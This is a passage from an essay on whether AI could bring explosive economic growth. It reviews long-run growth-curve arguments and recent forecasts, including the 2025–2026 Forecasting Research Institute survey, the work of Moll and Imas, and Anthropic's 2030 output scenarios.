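Davidson argues that the curve can't be used to predict when AI would restart the feedback behind the old acceleration. He therefore rejects the inference some people draw, that transformative AI is likely soon because the curve makes explosive growth likely soon and only AI could plausibly bring it about. He would take Roodman's projections much more seriously once AI had restarted that feedback.

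Reasoning from AI to growth works better than the reverse. A forecaster can estimate how likely it is that AI will be able to do most work by some date, and then how likely explosive growth would be if it could. In the example, both estimates can be reasons to change the 0.3 for a new phase or the 0.05 for a restart. If evidence about AI raises the chance of a restart to 0.2, the total rises from 17% to 27% without any change to the fitted curves.

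In the usual theoretical result, explosive growth requires machines to do all research and all production. In *A note on historical economic growth*, Karnofsky says he thinks automating research alone would be enough, and that growth would begin to speed up even earlier if automation moved faster than it has in the past. An early rise in growth would be worth looking for, though it might be hard to distinguish from an ordinary boom.

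### Forecasts from 2025 and 2026

Recent forecasts of AI's effect on growth mostly start from evidence other than the long-run curve. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports the most careful survey. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the same title, the survey covered 69 economists, 52 AI specialists, 38 forecasters with excellent records and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. The median forecast for annual US growth was 2.5% in every group. Government agencies and private forecasters typically expect 2.0% in the medium run and 1.7% in the long run.

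On average, the economists gave a 61% probability to moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030. Karger and colleagues also asked about a rapid scenario, in which AI systems surpass people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030 and do them as cheaply and reliably as people. In that scenario, the economists' median forecast for growth by 2050 was 3.5%. Experts disagreed about the long run mostly because they disagreed about what very capable AI would do to the economy, and less because they disagreed about how soon it would arrive.

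These answers are evidence against inferring explosive growth directly from powerful AI. But the economists based them partly on historical growth rates, along with slow adoption, an aging population and shortages of infrastructure. Those historical rates come largely from the same two centuries of steady growth that are in dispute, so the survey is not fully independent evidence for the steady trend. A median also doesn't show how much probability people give to extreme outcomes. Someone whose central forecast is 3.5% may still give 30% growth a real chance, and the range of answers widened considerably in the rapid scenario.

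Other estimates that Karger and colleagues review differ widely. Daron Acemoglu expects AI to add about 0.07 percentage points to annual productivity growth, because he thinks most of the tasks it can now affect are of low value or hard to automate reliably. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu put the chance of explosive growth by 2100 at about 50% if developers build AI that can broadly replace human labor. The two estimates hardly conflict, because Acemoglu's is about realistic near-term adoption, while Erdil and Besiroglu's assumes a technology that does not yet exist.

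In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, the economists Moll and Imas (2026) expect AI to become extremely capable, but they call growth above 10% a year in the next 10 to 15 years extremely unlikely and think 4 or 5% is a more reasonable baseline. They recommend thinking about levels before growth rates. Over 15 years, growth of 4.7% a year would make a country twice as rich, 16.6% would make it ten times as rich, and explosive growth of 30% would make it about fifty times as rich.

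Moll and Imas accept that a textbook growth model can produce an explosion once machines replace workers, but they object that five assumptions must all hold: automation spreads quickly through the whole economy, people keep spending on what machines make, there is enough demand and investment, cyberattacks do not destroy much of the gain, and AI speeds up research explosively. If each assumption had an independent 70% chance of holding, all five would hold only 17% of the time. Moll and Imas give no such probabilities, and the assumptions are not independent, since fast automation would make faster research more likely. Explosive growth might also occur even if one of them partly failed. Their argument is strongest on the speed of change, and they make no claim about 2080 or 2100. They have also bet that American income per person will grow by less than 15% in every year through 2033.

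Anthropic's economists have published a much higher figure, though not as a prediction. Financial Express' *$44 trillion US economy by 2030?* describes three scenarios from a model that treats each job as a collection of tasks. Compared with a world without AI, American output in 2030 is 1.6% higher in the modest scenario, 8.3% higher in the substantial one and 32.4% higher in the extreme one, where annual growth reaches 15%, half the rate that counts as explosive. The extreme scenario assumes that AI repeatedly improves itself, does nearly all knowledge work unaided and spreads through businesses very fast. According to Report.az's *AI rapidly improving, could vastly boost US GDP, Anthropic's Clark tells policymakers* (2026), the company's co-founder Jack Clark presented this scenario's output of $44 trillion in October and admitted that it "sounds very outlandish". The model can be used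 to calculate what follows from these assumptions, but not to show that they are likely.

A Financial Times survey from the same month used a less demanding question. *AI经济增长的赢家，可能不只有中美* (冷眸, 2026) reports that 54% of 94 economists expected many or nearly all of the G20 economies to gain significantly from AI within ten years. An economist could agree with that whether they expected an extra half a percentage point of growth or growth of 30% a year.
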